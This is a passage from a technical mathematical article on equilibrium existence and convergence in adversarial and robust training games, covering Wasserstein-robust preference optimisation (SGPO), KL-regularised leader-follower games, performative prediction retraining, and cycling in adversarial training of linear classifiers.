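No other distribution in the ball reaches that value either, because the slope of log σ is below one everywhere. The same is true for every policy, so the adversary never has a best response. Therefore, for any positive ε, the game has no Stackelberg equilibrium under Chu and colleagues' definition.

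The mistake in the proof is in how it handles two notions of convergence. Distributions converge weakly if the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges. Convergence in Wasserstein distance of order one also requires the average distance from a fixed point to converge to its value under the limit, as Gao and Kleywegt (2016) recall in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. Chu and colleagues show only that this average stays bounded across the ball. For Pₙ, the average distance from 0 is ε at every n, but it is 0 under the limit. Lanzetti, Bolognani and Dörfler (2022) give the corresponding example for squared distances in *First-order Conditions for Optimization in the Wasserstein Space*. They put probability 1/n² on n and the rest on 0, and the Wasserstein distance to the weak limit stays at 1.

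Weierstrass's theorem needs a compact ball and a continuous payoff, and switching to weak convergence still doesn't provide both. Under Wasserstein convergence the payoff is continuous, but the ball isn't compact. Weak convergence makes the ball compact at the expense of continuity, since the payoff falls towards −0.793 along the sequence Pₙ but equals −0.693 at the weak limit, where all the mass is at 0.

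A later step of the proof contains another slip, which is easier to fix. To show that the leader has a best commitment, Chu and colleagues rely on the fact that the adversary's moves don't suddenly disappear, but they need to show that new moves don't suddenly appear. Their balls satisfy both conditions. If the centre moves by a distance d, replacing a share d/(ε + d) of any distribution in the old ball with the new centre gives a distribution that lies in the new ball and is at most d away from the original. A small change of policy therefore changes the adversary's options only slightly.

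The leader's half of the theorem holds even without this step. V equals the DPO objective minus ε, which is continuous in the policy, so a best commitment exists on a compact set of policies. The adversary can also get arbitrarily close to its limit. Against the reference model with ε = 0.1, it gets within 0.001 by moving about 1/700 of the probability to −70. But these nearly best replies don't converge, because when m is much larger than n, Pₘ and Pₙ are almost 2ε apart, the greatest possible distance between two points of the ball. An argument about training therefore can't rely on tracking how "the" worst-case distribution moves, since there is no definite distribution to follow.

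### When the adversary has a best response

Restricting the adversary to gaps between −B and B fixes the proof. The adversary then cannot move probability to arbitrarily large gaps, so weak convergence and Wasserstein convergence coincide. This makes the ball compact and the payoff continuous. The ball still changes continuously with the policy, so an equilibrium exists by the standard argument.

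The bound has to restrict the gaps that the adversary can choose. Chu and colleagues list an optional assumption that either the policies' gaps are bounded or the gaps are clipped to an interval. Bounding the policies' gaps does not help, because a compact set of policies and a finite dataset already bound them, and the adversary can still choose gaps outside that range. Clipping works if it also applies to the adversary's gaps.

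The finite program in their algorithm imposes such a limit by confining the adversary to a window around the current gaps. The adversary that the algorithm computes therefore has an exact best response, although the one in the theorem has none. But Chu and colleagues let the developer set the ends of the window at quantiles of the current gaps. Some gaps then start outside the window, and the program forces the adversary to move them in. If this uses more than the budget ε, the adversary has no permitted move. Their other option, a window that extends slightly beyond the smallest and largest gaps, avoids this problem.

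If gaps may take any value, the answer depends on how fast the loss grows. *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* (Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2021) considers Wasserstein distances of any order p, where the budget limits the average p-th power of the distance moved. If the central distribution has a finite p-th moment, the worst-case loss is finite exactly when the loss grows no faster than the p-th power of distance. The adversary can achieve this worst case if the loss grows no faster than some power strictly below p, or, on a bounded space, no faster than the p-th power itself. When the worst case is achievable and the central distribution consists of N data points, some worst-case distribution uses at most N + 1 points, so the adversary's reply has a short description.

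SGPO is a borderline case because its loss, −log σ, grows linearly as the gap goes to minus infinity, and its distance has order one. The worst-case loss is therefore finite, but the guarantee that the adversary can achieve it doesn't apply. Two simple losses show that in borderline cases the adversary may or may not be able to achieve it. If all the data is at 0 and the loss is max(0, ξ), the adversary gets the greatest possible loss, ε, by moving everything to ε. If the loss is instead max(0, ξ − 1), the adversary can move probability 1/k to the point εk, which gives a loss of ε − 1/k once εk exceeds 1. This approaches ε as k grows but never reaches it, because the first unit of distance adds no loss and the adversary can always do better by moving less probability further.

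Gao and Kleywegt's duality theorem explains why this happens in SGPO. Suppose the adversary incurs a penalty λ for each unit of distance it moves a unit of probability. The worst-case loss is the minimum, over all λ ≥ 0, of λε plus the highest expected loss the adversary can achieve after subtracting the penalty. If λ is below one, the adversary can gain without limit by moving probability further out. If λ is one or more, moving never gives a net gain, and the total is λε plus the ordinary loss. The minimum is therefore at λ = 1, and the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus ε. At that penalty, each unit of probability moved leaves the adversary slightly worse off than if it had stayed put. The adversary therefore benefits from using its whole budget while moving as little probability as possible, and it can always move less by moving it further.

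A developer can also repair the game by changing the order of the distance from one to two, without limiting the gaps. Moving probability to −n then counts as n² per unit instead of n, so the adversary no longer benefits from creating very distant gaps. Since the loss grows only linearly, Yue and colleagues' condition holds and the adversary has a best response. Against the reference model with a radius of 0.1, the adversary lowers every gap by 0.1, giving a payoff of −0.744.

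This change also makes the robust problem differ from DPO. For two pairs and the same radius, the worst case is −0.392 for a policy with gaps of 0 and 4, and −0.387 for one with two gaps of 0.85. DPO ranks these policies in the opposite order. The drawback of order two is that large errors use up much of the adversary's allowed radius even when they are rare, and swapped labels produce such errors. If swapped labels are the main worry, a cap on each shift describes the problem better.

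### A formula for the equilibrium when both players pay to leave a reference policy

Formenti and colleagues give a short proof of a much stronger result for a general version of their disagreement game. In this version, the follower tries to raise a utility u(x, y, y′) of the prompt, the response and the reply, and the leader tries to lower it. The theorem holds for any such utility, but it requires the sets of prompts and responses to be finite. A policy is then a finite list of probabilities, so the set of policies is compact and the payoff is continuous, and an equilibrium exists by the standard argument.

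Positive penalties for leaving the reference policies also make the equilibrium unique. After seeing x and y, the follower chooses a distribution q over replies to maximise

Σ q(y′) u(x, y, y′) − τ_F KL(q ‖ ω_ref).

Let Z be the sum of ω_ref(y′|x, y) · exp(u(x, y, y′)/τ_F) over all replies, and let ω* be the distribution whose probabilities are those terms divided by Z. Substituting ω* into the objective turns it into

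τ_F log Z − τ_F KL(q ‖ ω*).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is zero when q equals ω* and positive otherwise, so ω* is the only best response and v(y) = τ_F log Z is the follower's value after y. The leader then minimises Σ π(y) v(y) + τ_L KL(π ‖ π_ref). The same substitution, with the sign of v reversed, gives the unique solution

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(−v(y)/τ_L).

Both penalties matter for uniqueness. Without the follower's penalty, the follower could choose either of two replies with equal utility. Without the leader's penalty, the leader may never play some response, and the follower's reply to that response could be anything.

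As an example, suppose there are two responses, A and B, and two possible replies to each. After A the follower's utilities are 0 and 1, and after B they are 0.4 and 0.6. Both reference policies choose evenly, and both penalties are 0.1. After A,

v(A) = 0.1 · log(½(e⁰ + e¹⁰)) = 0.931,

and after B,

v(B) = 0.1 · log(½(e⁴ + e⁶)) = 0.543.

The leader is e^((0.931 − 0.543)/0.1), or about 48, times as likely to play B as A, so it plays B with probability 0.980. It prefers B because the follower can choose its reply. If the follower used its reference policy instead, A and B would each give the leader an average loss of 0.5, and the leader would play them with equal probability.

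| Follower's penalty | Leader's penalty | Follower's value after A | Follower's value after B | Probability that the leader plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 | 0.6 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.931 | 0.543 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.620 | 0.505 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.931 | 0.543 | 60% |

Each row gives an equilibrium of a different game, and in the last three rows that equilibrium is unique. But a larger penalty on either player moves the leader back towards its reference policy, so a developer who adds penalties to guarantee uniqueness should check how much the penalties have changed the equilibrium.

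The same theorem covers the game between language models studied by Pásztor and colleagues if u is the probability that people prefer the follower's reply. The change can be large in such games. In their example with a preference cycle among A, B and C, the leader always chooses A when there are no penalties. With uniform references and both penalties at 0.1, it chooses A 50% of the time, B 35% and C 15%.

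The follower's penalty matters even more for long responses. Suppose the reference policy gives a fifty-token reply an average probability of 37% per token, so that the whole reply has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰. With τ_F = 0.1, always choosing that reply would incur a penalty of 5. The variance of the preference models' predictions is at most 0.25, so the follower at equilibrium almost never writes the reply, however much the models disagree about it. The leader therefore gets almost no protection against bad replies unless the reference policy might plausibly produce them.

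The formula also assumes that each player can set its probabilities separately for every prompt and response. A neural network shares its parameters across all of them, so it may be unable to represent π* or ω*. The standard argument can still prove that an equilibrium exists for networks with bounded parameters, but uniqueness doesn't automatically follow. Formenti and colleagues give an algorithm that approaches this equilibrium in small steps.

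### When a Nash equilibrium exists as well

The standard argument that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists doesn't use convexity, so it can apply to games that have no Nash equilibrium. The earlier quadratic game f(x, y) = −(1/2)x² + 2xy − y², with x and y both between −1 and 1, meets every condition of the argument. It has a Stackelberg equilibrium at (0, 0) but no Nash equilibrium in single moves.

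*New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which robust optimisation has a Nash equilibrium. The adversary, which the paper calls nature, moves probability within a fixed transport budget, and the ambiguity set doesn't depend on the leader's decision. The main requirement is that the leader chooses from a convex set and its loss is convex in its decision. The leader attains its optimum if the loss is suitably continuous and the leader can't keep improving its result by making its decision ever larger. Nature attains its optimum if the loss grows more slowly with distance than the transport cost does, as in Yue and colleagues' theorem. Under these conditions, and mild ones that keep the values finite, the two orders of play give the same value and the two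 optimal moves form a Nash equilibrium.

This theorem doesn't apply to SGPO as published, because SGPO's ambiguity set depends on the policy. A similar argument works for the repaired version if the policy has a separate score for every response. The payoff is then linear in the follower's choice and concave in the scores. Bounding the scores makes the leader's strategy set compact and convex, so a standard minimax theorem gives a Nash equilibrium. For a neural network with bounded parameters, only a Stackelberg equilibrium is guaranteed.

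Even when a Nash equilibrium exists, a best response to the leader's equilibrium move need not be the follower's equilibrium move. In the game with payoff f(x, y) = xy and both moves between −1 and 1, the leader's best commitment is x = 0, since any other x lets the follower achieve |x|. Every y is a best response to x = 0, because the payoff is 0 whatever the follower does. But only y = 0 belongs to the Nash equilibrium, because if y were 1, for example, the leader would move to x = −1.

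In image classification, Shafiee and colleagues found that the images in nature's best response, as computed by an optimisation program, fooled only the algorithm, whereas those in its Nash strategy could also fool a person. A best response only has to exploit one classifier, but a Nash strategy must keep the loss as high as possible whichever classifier the leader chooses from its set. The Nash strategy is therefore a more useful source of test data for models other than the one under attack. It is also harder to compute, because nature must account for how the leader would adapt.

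### Ties in general-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the follower's best responses to a given commitment all give the leader the same payoff, but in a general-sum game they can give the leader very different payoffs. Whether the leader has a best commitment can then depend on which best response the follower picks.

The second part of Berge's theorem shows why. If a sequence of commitments converges, and best responses to them converge too, then the limit of the responses is a best response to the limiting commitment. But the limiting commitment may have other best responses as well. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, the leader's payoff at the limit is at least as high as the value it was approaching. If the follower breaks ties against the leader, the leader's payoff can drop suddenly at the limit, as it does for the leader that stops running a filter.

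This is why the leader in Garrido-Merchán's two-by-two game has no best commitment against an unhelpful follower. When the leader plays A with probability p, the follower gains 1 − 2p by playing B instead of A. The leader's payoff is therefore 3 + p, which rises with p until p reaches one half. At that point the follower is indifferent and can switch to A, which cuts the leader's payoff to 1 + p.

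Gao and colleagues define equilibrium so that the leader optimises over both its own move and the follower's tied best replies, which assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This assumption has no effect in their zero-sum game, but it could matter if the definition were reused for a general-sum game such as that of Huang and colleagues. The resulting commitment could look robust under the definition and still do badly against an adversary that optimises equally well but breaks ties differently.

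An adversary that optimises only approximately causes the same problem near a tie. If the leader commits to p = 0.49, the follower prefers B by just 0.02, so an adversary with a larger optimisation error may choose A, which lowers the leader's payoff by 2. A leader that expects errors of up to 0.1 should keep p slightly below 0.45. It then gets about 3.45 instead of 3.5, a small loss in return for making the follower's preference for B larger than the error.

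Penalising the follower for leaving a reference policy removes the ties altogether, since its best response is then unique and changes smoothly with p. With a uniform reference and a penalty of 0.1, the follower plays B with probability σ((1 − 2p)/0.1), and the leader's payoff is

1 + p + 2σ((1 − 2p)/0.1).

This is a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, so it has a maximum. The leader does best at about p = 0.32, where the follower plays B 97% of the time and the leader gets 3.27.

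## Alternating full best responses: when they settle and when they cycle

The most direct way to look for an equilibrium is to have the players take turns, each fully optimising against the other's latest move. Whether their moves settle depends on how strongly each player reacts to the other. In some games with exactly one equilibrium, the players overshoot it by more each round. Adversarial training can also fail to settle, even with a linear classifier.

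### When a round of replies contracts

Write R_F(x) for the follower's best response to x, and R_L(y) for the leader's best response to y. Suppose both are Lipschitz, meaning that a constant limits how fast each reply changes:

|R_F(x) − R_F(x′)| ≤ K_F |x − x′| and |R_L(y) − R_L(y′)| ≤ K_L |y − y′|.

One round takes the leader from x to R_L(R_F(x)). If two starting points are a distance d apart, the follower's replies to them are at most K_F·d apart, and the leader's next moves are at most K_L·K_F·d apart. When K_L·K_F is below one, the round is a contraction, so the players approach the same Nash equilibrium from any start. In a zero-sum game, this is also a Stackelberg equilibrium.

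The constants come from the curvature of the payoff. Suppose the leader's loss curves upward in x with a second derivative of at least γ, and a change of one unit in y changes the slope in x by at most β. Let x be the best response to y, and x′ the best response to y′. The slope at x is zero when the follower plays y, so it is at most β|y − y′| in size when the follower plays y′. With the follower at y′, the slope is zero at x′ and changes by at least γ per unit of distance from there. Hence |x − x′| ≤ (β/γ)|y − y′|, and K_L can be β/γ. If the loss curves downward in y with a second derivative of at least η in size, the same argument gives K_F = β/η. The players therefore settle if

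β² < γη.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the follower replies by changing only its second coordinate and the leader reacts only to the first, play settles after one round even if both constants are 10. The condition also assumes that every move has a single best response. Chu and colleagues also use a contraction to prove their convergence theorem for SGPO.

### One equilibrium, three outcomes

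In the first quadratic game, (a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y² with a and c positive, the best responses are y = bx/c and x = −by/a. Each round therefore multiplies x by −b²/(ac). This factor is negative, so the leader overshoots zero every round.

The table follows the leader from x = 1 with a = c = 1 and gives the value function V at each point. The equilibrium is at zero in every row.

| b | Factor per round | Leader's moves | V at those moves |
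|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 1, −0.25, 0.0625 | 0.625, 0.039, 0.002 |
| 1 | −1 | 1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | −4 | 1, −4, 16 | 2.5, 40, 640 |

With b = 0.5 the players converge, and with b = 1 they repeat the same two moves forever. With b = 2 they diverge, and the leader's worst-case loss grows sixteenfold every round, even though neither player makes an optimisation error. The leader picks the best x against the follower's current reply, but the follower changes that reply as soon as x changes.

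A larger b makes the best commitment easier to identify because V curves more steeply around zero. But it also makes the follower's best response more sensitive to x and the leader's more sensitive to y, so alternating best responses works less well.

Bounding the moves doesn't restore convergence. If b = 2 and both players are limited to moves between −1 and 1, a leader starting at 0.1 moves to −0.4, then to 1, and then alternates between −1 and 1. A developer who keeps parameters within limits may therefore see a steady cycle where unbounded updates would diverge.

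### Penalising large moves by the leader

A proximal step discourages the leader from moving far in one round. After the follower replies to x_t with y_t, the leader minimises

f(x, y_t) + (λ/2)(x − x_t)².

In the quadratic game, setting the slope to zero gives ax + by_t + λ(x − x_t) = 0. Substituting y_t = bx_t/c then gives

x_{t+1} = [(λ − b²/c)/(a + λ)] · x_t.

The factor is always below one, because a + b²/c is positive. It is above minus one exactly when λ > (b²/c − a)/2, so this is the condition for convergence. For the diverging game with a = c = 1 and b = 2, λ must exceed 1.5.

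| λ | Factor per round |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4 |
| 1 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 0.95 |

A developer who doesn't know b and c should start with a large λ and reduce it, because too large a penalty only slows convergence, while the updates diverge if the penalty is too small.

The penalty works because it turns the leader's step into gradient descent on V. The slope of V is (a + b²/c)x, so the update is the same as

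x_{t+1} = x_t − V′(x_t)/(a + λ).

The leader still ignores the follower's next reply when it optimises, but it moves only a short distance before the follower replies again, so its information about the follower stays nearly up to date. At λ = b²/c, the step reaches the minimum of V.

With several variables, the same λ has to work for all of them. Suppose the game consists of two independent copies, one with b = 2 and one with b = 0.5. The first copy converges only if λ is above 1.5, while the second converges fastest at λ = 0.25. The best compromise is λ = 2.125, which shrinks the error in both copies to 60% of its previous size each round.

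The penalty can also help when the leader has no best response. In the second quadratic game, where a = −1 and b = c = 2, a penalty with λ above 1.5 gives the leader a best response and makes the players converge to the Stackelberg equilibrium at (0, 0). The proximal procedure can stay at this point even though it is not a Nash equilibrium, because the procedure only requires the leader's slope to be zero there.

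### Retraining on data that reacts to the model

When a bank scores loan applicants with a new model, applicants may adjust their finances in response. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens if the bank retrains on the new data, deploys the result and repeats. The bank is the leader, and the population is the follower, which responds to a model θ with a data distribution D(θ). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of later work, treats adversarial attacks as another case of data that reacts to the model.

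In each round, the bank picks the model with the lowest expected loss on D(θ_t), the data the previous model produced. A stable point is a model that this retraining leaves unchanged. A stable point is not necessarily the bank's best commitment, but it is close to one under further conditions on the loss.

The convergence theorem needs three constants. The sensitivity ρ limits the follower's reply: the Wasserstein distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ρ times the distance between θ and θ′. The loss must be strongly convex in θ, with curvature of at least γ for every data point. It must also be smooth, meaning that its gradient in θ changes by at most β per unit of change in either θ or the data point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one retraining brings any two models at least as close together as

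new distance ≤ (ρβ/γ) × old distance.

If ρ < γ/β, retraining therefore converges to a unique stable point, and each round multiplies the error by at most ρβ/γ. The theorem guarantees a 1,000-fold reduction in error after 10 rounds when ρβ/γ = 0.5, and after 66 rounds when ρβ/γ = 0.9.

The proof adapts the argument for β/γ above, with a distribution as the follower's move. If a function changes by at most β per unit of distance, its average changes by at most β times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. The average gradient therefore changes by at most βρ times the distance between the old models. Strong convexity then limits how far the optimum can move. The population's reply has constant ρ and the bank's has constant β/γ, so the condition is again that their product is below one.

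### Why the threshold is tight

Perdomo and colleagues show that the threshold cannot be higher, using an example with squared loss (v − θ)² and an outcome v that always equals 1 + ρθ. Here β = γ, so the threshold is ρ = 1. Retraining sets the next model to 1 + ρθ_t, and we start from θ = 0. With ρ = 0.5, retraining gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the stable point 2. With ρ = 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there is no stable point. With ρ = 2, there is a stable point at −1, but retraining gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, moving further from it at each step.

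The loss (γ/2)θ² − βvθ gives the same result when β is larger than γ. If v = ρθ_t, the next model is (ρβ/γ)θ_t. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that no faster rate than the theorem's can be guaranteed, because on some problems the error shrinks no faster than (ρβ/γ)^t.

Strong convexity is necessary too. Suppose the loss is vθ, where the model θ must lie between −1 and 1 and the outcome is v = ρθ. If the current model is slightly positive, v is positive and the leader's best reply is −1. The next outcome is then negative, so the best reply is 1, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever. This happens for every positive ρ, however small, because the best reply jumps between 1 and −1 when v changes sign.

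A jump in the follower's reply can also prevent convergence. In another of their examples, the model is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the model is at least one half and 1 otherwise. With squared loss, retraining alternates between 1 and 0. Both models have a loss of 1 on the data they cause, the worst possible, while a model of one half would have a loss of 0.25.

The threshold is tight for the whole class of problems, but on a particular problem retraining may converge well beyond it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring with 18,357 records, in which applicants could change three of ten features. Retraining converged within a few rounds at low sensitivities and failed to converge at high ones. Only the lowest sensitivity they tried, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. A developer therefore has to check whether a run that violates the condition still converges.

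### Using older data and slower reactions

Khorsandi and colleagues give a second convergence condition, which uses the χ² divergence instead of the Wasserstein distance to measure changes in the data. The loss must be strongly convex in the model's predictions rather than its parameters, which is more realistic for neural networks. But the set of available prediction functions must still be convex, and networks of a fixed size don't generally satisfy that. A ratio computed from the sensitivity, the largest gradient and the strong convexity must also be below one.

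They also propose retraining on an equal mixture of the last two datasets, and claim that this converges for ratios up to about 1.155. Mixing helps in the first quadratic game. If the leader best-responds to the average of the follower's last two replies, the updates converge whenever b²/(ac) is below 2, whereas without averaging it must be below 1. The case with b = 1, which otherwise cycles forever, therefore converges.

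A small example shows that the general claim is too strong. It has two equally common groups, and the model's predictions for them, p and q, are restricted to the disc p² + q² ≤ 1. Outcomes are always 100 or −100. Rotating the point (p, q) by 10 degrees and multiplying it by 1.1 gives the average outcomes in the two groups. With squared loss, the ratio is about 1.11, and the only stable point is (0, 0). But from almost any other start, retraining on the mixture moves the predictions outward and then around the edge of the disc forever, advancing by nearly 7 degrees a round.

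Mixing old and new data cancels overshoots in opposite directions, but not a steady drift in one direction. The same is true of slow reactions, as in the environments Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, where only some people respond to each new model. If half respond each round in the quadratic game, the updates converge when b²/(ac) is below 3, rather than below 1. In the example where v = 1 + 2θ, however, the model diverges even with mixing, slow reactions or a proximal penalty of any size, because every reply pushes it further in the same direction.

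Zero-sum quadratic games with positive a and c can't drift in this way, because the factor −b²/(ac) is never positive. With matrices in place of a, b and c, the factors along each direction are still real and never positive. A large enough proximal penalty therefore always works in these games, but it may fail in a general-sum game.

### A classifier that changes sign every round

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, show that full best responses can cycle in adversarial training itself. Their leader is a linear classifier with a weight w_i for each feature u_i of the input. It predicts the label v, which is 1 or −1, from the sign of Σ w_i u_i. Its loss is

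E[max(0, 1 − v Σ w_i u_i)] + (γ/2) Σ w_i².

The first term, the hinge loss, penalises predictions that are wrong or only narrowly right. The adversary may change every feature of every example by up to ε.

Given the label, the features are independent, and feature i has mean vμ_i. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μ_i| ≤ ε, which means the adversary can shift its mean to zero or past it. These features can still be useful on clean data, because many weak signals together may identify the label almost perfectly.

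The worst perturbation against a given classifier is −vε sign(w), where sign(w) is 1, 0 or −1 for each feature. It pushes every feature in the direction that hurts the current classifier, and it is the same for all examples with the same label.

Suppose a feature has μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and its weight is positive. Among examples labelled 1, the attack moves the feature's mean from 0.01 to −0.01. Low values now indicate the label 1, so a classifier trained on the attacked data gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary starts again from the clean data and reverses the attack, which raises the mean to 0.03. The next classifier gives the feature a positive weight, and the cycle repeats.

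Balcan and colleagues prove that a nonzero weight on any non-robust feature becomes zero or switches sign in the next round. The squared change in the weights in each round is therefore at least the sum of the squared weights on non-robust features.

Proving that the classifier never converges also requires showing that these weights don't shrink to zero. Suppose there is one robust feature that equals the label with probability p, and many weak features whose means are less than ε/2. If there are enough weak features, their variances are bounded, and γ is large enough, the weak features always carry at least a fixed share of the total squared weight. The total also stays above a positive constant. If the classifier converged, its changes would shrink to zero and so would the weights on the weak features, which contradicts these lower bounds.

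The game still has a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium contains the same classifier, which gives zero weight to all non-robust features. The equilibrium adversary shifts the mean of each non-robust feature to zero, so the feature has no predictive value. Alternating play cannot settle at this equilibrium, because once a feature's weight is zero, the adversary's perturbation −vε sign(w) no longer changes that feature, and the next classifier generally starts using it again.

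### Minimising V gives a robust classifier

A leader that accounts for the adversary's reply can use the same formula for the attack. Substituting −vε sign(w) into the loss gives

V(w) = E[max(0, 1 − v Σ w_i u_i + ε Σ |w_i|)] + (γ/2) Σ w_i².

The new term, ε Σ |w_i|, raises the loss for any weight, positive or negative. A weight of 1 on a feature with μ = 0.01 improves the average margin by 0.01 but lets the attack reduce it by 0.02. A weight of zero is therefore better, and Balcan and colleagues prove that every minimiser of V puts zero weight on non-robust features. V is also convex, so ordinary optimisation can find the minimum.

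An experiment compared the two methods on artificial data with one robust feature, correct 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak features with mean and standard deviation 0.01. The perturbation limit ε was 0.02. Under alternating training, the weights kept fluctuating, and the final classifier labelled every clean test example correctly but was robust on none of them. Minimising V directly gave 70% on both measures, as expected of a classifier that relies on the robust feature. These settings don't satisfy the non-convergence theorem's conditions, so the cycle evidently occurs in more cases than the theorem guarantees.

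They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with an attack that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with direct minimisation and 20% with alternating training. The weights under alternating training kept changing from round to round, by almost three times as much as under direct minimisation.

Another experiment varied the number of gradient steps the classifier took between attacks. With one step per round, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. A second step lowered the accuracy of alternating training by about 10%, and a third by almost 20%. Balcan and colleagues call this surprising, but the quadratic game suggests an explanation. The first gradient step after a new attack descends V, while later steps in the same round optimise against an outdated attack. Practical adversarial training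 usually takes few steps between attacks, so the theorem about full best responses doesn't imply that it will cycle.

### The jump in the adversary's reply

Balcan and colleagues attribute the cycle to a perturbation large enough to carry features across the decision boundary. In terms of the contraction condition, the cause is the jump in sign(w) at zero. If a weight changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the attack on that feature changes by 2ε. No finite constant bounds the change in the adversary's reply relative to the change in the weights, so the product condition fails however small ε is.

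The jump doesn't affect a robust feature whose weight stays positive, because the attack on that feature stays the same from round to round. It matters for non-robust features because their equilibrium weight is zero, which is where the jump occurs.

A model with one feature shows the mechanism. As long as every margin is below 1, the hinge loss is linear, and the game reduces to

f(w, δ) = 1 − w(μ + δ) + (γ/2)w²,

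where δ is the amount that the adversary adds to the feature's mean among examples labelled 1. The classifier's best response is w = (μ + δ)/γ, and the adversary's is δ = −ε sign(w). With μ = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.01, the classifier alternates between w = −1 and w = 3. The minimum of V is at w = 0.

### Smoothing the adversary's reply

A transport penalty makes the adversary pay for the distance it moves the data. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi introduced this approach to adversarial training in 2018, replacing a fixed limit on the adversary with a penalty on the squared distance. In the one-feature model, the adversary would maximise

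f(w, δ) − (c/2)δ².

The adversary's best response is then δ = −w/c, which changes gradually as w passes through zero. This is the first quadratic game with a = γ and b = −1, except that its centre is shifted. Each round multiplies the displacement from equilibrium by −1/(γc), so the players converge if c > 1/γ, where 1/γ = 100 in this example.

| Penalty c | Factor per round | Equilibrium weight | Share of the feature's mean that the adversary removes |
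|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 200 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | −10 | 0.09 | 91% |

When the penalty is large enough for convergence, the adversary removes less than half of the feature's mean. The classifier therefore keeps substantial weight on a feature that an attacker with the original limit of 0.02 could reverse. To train against a stronger adversary, a developer can lower c and add a proximal penalty for the classifier. At c = 10, a proximal coefficient above 0.045 is enough for convergence, and the classifier's equilibrium weight on the feature is only 0.09.

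The penalty has to grow faster than the distance. If it were proportional to the distance, the adversary would do nothing until |w| reached the penalty per unit of distance, and would then jump to the largest perturbation allowed. KL penalties like those of Formenti and colleagues also make switches gradual for players that choose probabilities.

*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) gives a general bound on how much the adversary's reply changes with θ. The penalty must be large enough to outweigh any upward curvature of the loss in the data, so that the adversary's penalised payoff curves downward by at least some η > 0. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the data changes by at most β per unit change in θ, the adversary's reply then changes by at most β/η per unit. The argument requires a smooth loss, so it covers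 the logistic loss but not the hinge loss, which has a corner.

They apply this to a leader facing a reacting population and an adversary at once. In each round, the leader collects data from the population's response to the latest model. The adversary moves each data point to its worst penalised position, and the leader retrains on the moved points. With a constant penalty (c/2) × distance², and β also limiting how the gradient in θ changes with the data, each round multiplies the error by at most

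(1/γ) · [ρβ(c/η) + β²/η].

The first term comes from the population, whose shift the adversary can amplify by c/η. The second comes from the adversary's own reaction to the model. If the population doesn't react, ρ is zero and the factor is β²/(γη), as in the general condition. As c grows, the adversary's effect becomes negligible and the factor approaches ρβ/γ, the ratio in the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues. Adding an adversary therefore increases the factor, so retraining that is stable for a given population may no longer be stable once training is robust.

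Wang, Wang and Johansson also allow the adversary's best response to be approximate. If its error is at most e and the factor above is k, the leader ends up within βe/(γ(1 − k)) of the stable point. At k = 0.9 this bound is ten times βe/γ, so the adversary's error can shift the leader most when convergence is slow.

In their credit-scoring simulations, retraining with a penalty settled within 20 rounds at all four sensitivities they tried, from 1 to 100, though it oscillated more at the higher ones. The robust classifiers were more accurate than ordinarily retrained ones after applicants had responded, at every positive sensitivity, but less accurate when applicants didn't react.

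## A convergence proof for preference training, checked step by step

*Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a convergence theorem for SGPO, the game between a policy and a distribution of preference gaps. The theorem states that alternating updates started near the Stackelberg equilibrium converge to it linearly, meaning that each round multiplies the remaining error by at most a fixed number below one. The proof is incomplete at four points, and neither the current preprint nor the paper's NeurIPS 2025 page carries a correction. Most of these points can be fixed for the repaired game, in which the follower chooses how far to lower each pair's preference gap.

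### The theorem and the plan of its proof

In round t, the follower finds the worst distribution in the ball around the current policy's gaps:

P_t = argmin_{P : W(P, P̂_{π_t}) ≤ ε} E_{ξ∼P}[log σ(ξ)].

The leader then picks a new policy by weighing the worst-case payoff against a proximal penalty for moving away from π_t.

The proof has three steps. First, nearby policies should lead to nearby replies, and second, nearby replies should lead to nearby new policies. Third, these together make a round of updates a contraction, so Banach's fixed-point theorem gives a limit, which Chu and colleagues identify with the equilibrium. The argument relies on rewards that change gradually with the policy and on curvature in the leader's penalised problem. The plan is sensible, and Perdomo and colleagues use a similar one successfully for retraining.

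The theorem also requires an equilibrium to exist, but the game has none if gaps can take any real value. The rest of this check therefore assumes that every gap stays between −B and B, which ensures that a worst distribution exists.

### The leader's step loses one of the players

In the main text, the leader's step has the form

π_{t+1} = argmax_π { worst-case payoff at π_t − (λ/2)‖π − π_t‖² },

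up to the scaling of the penalty. The first term doesn't contain the new policy π, so it is the same whatever the leader chooses. Moving costs something and gains nothing, and the step returns π_t. Read literally, the updates stop at once from any starting policy, including an untrained one.

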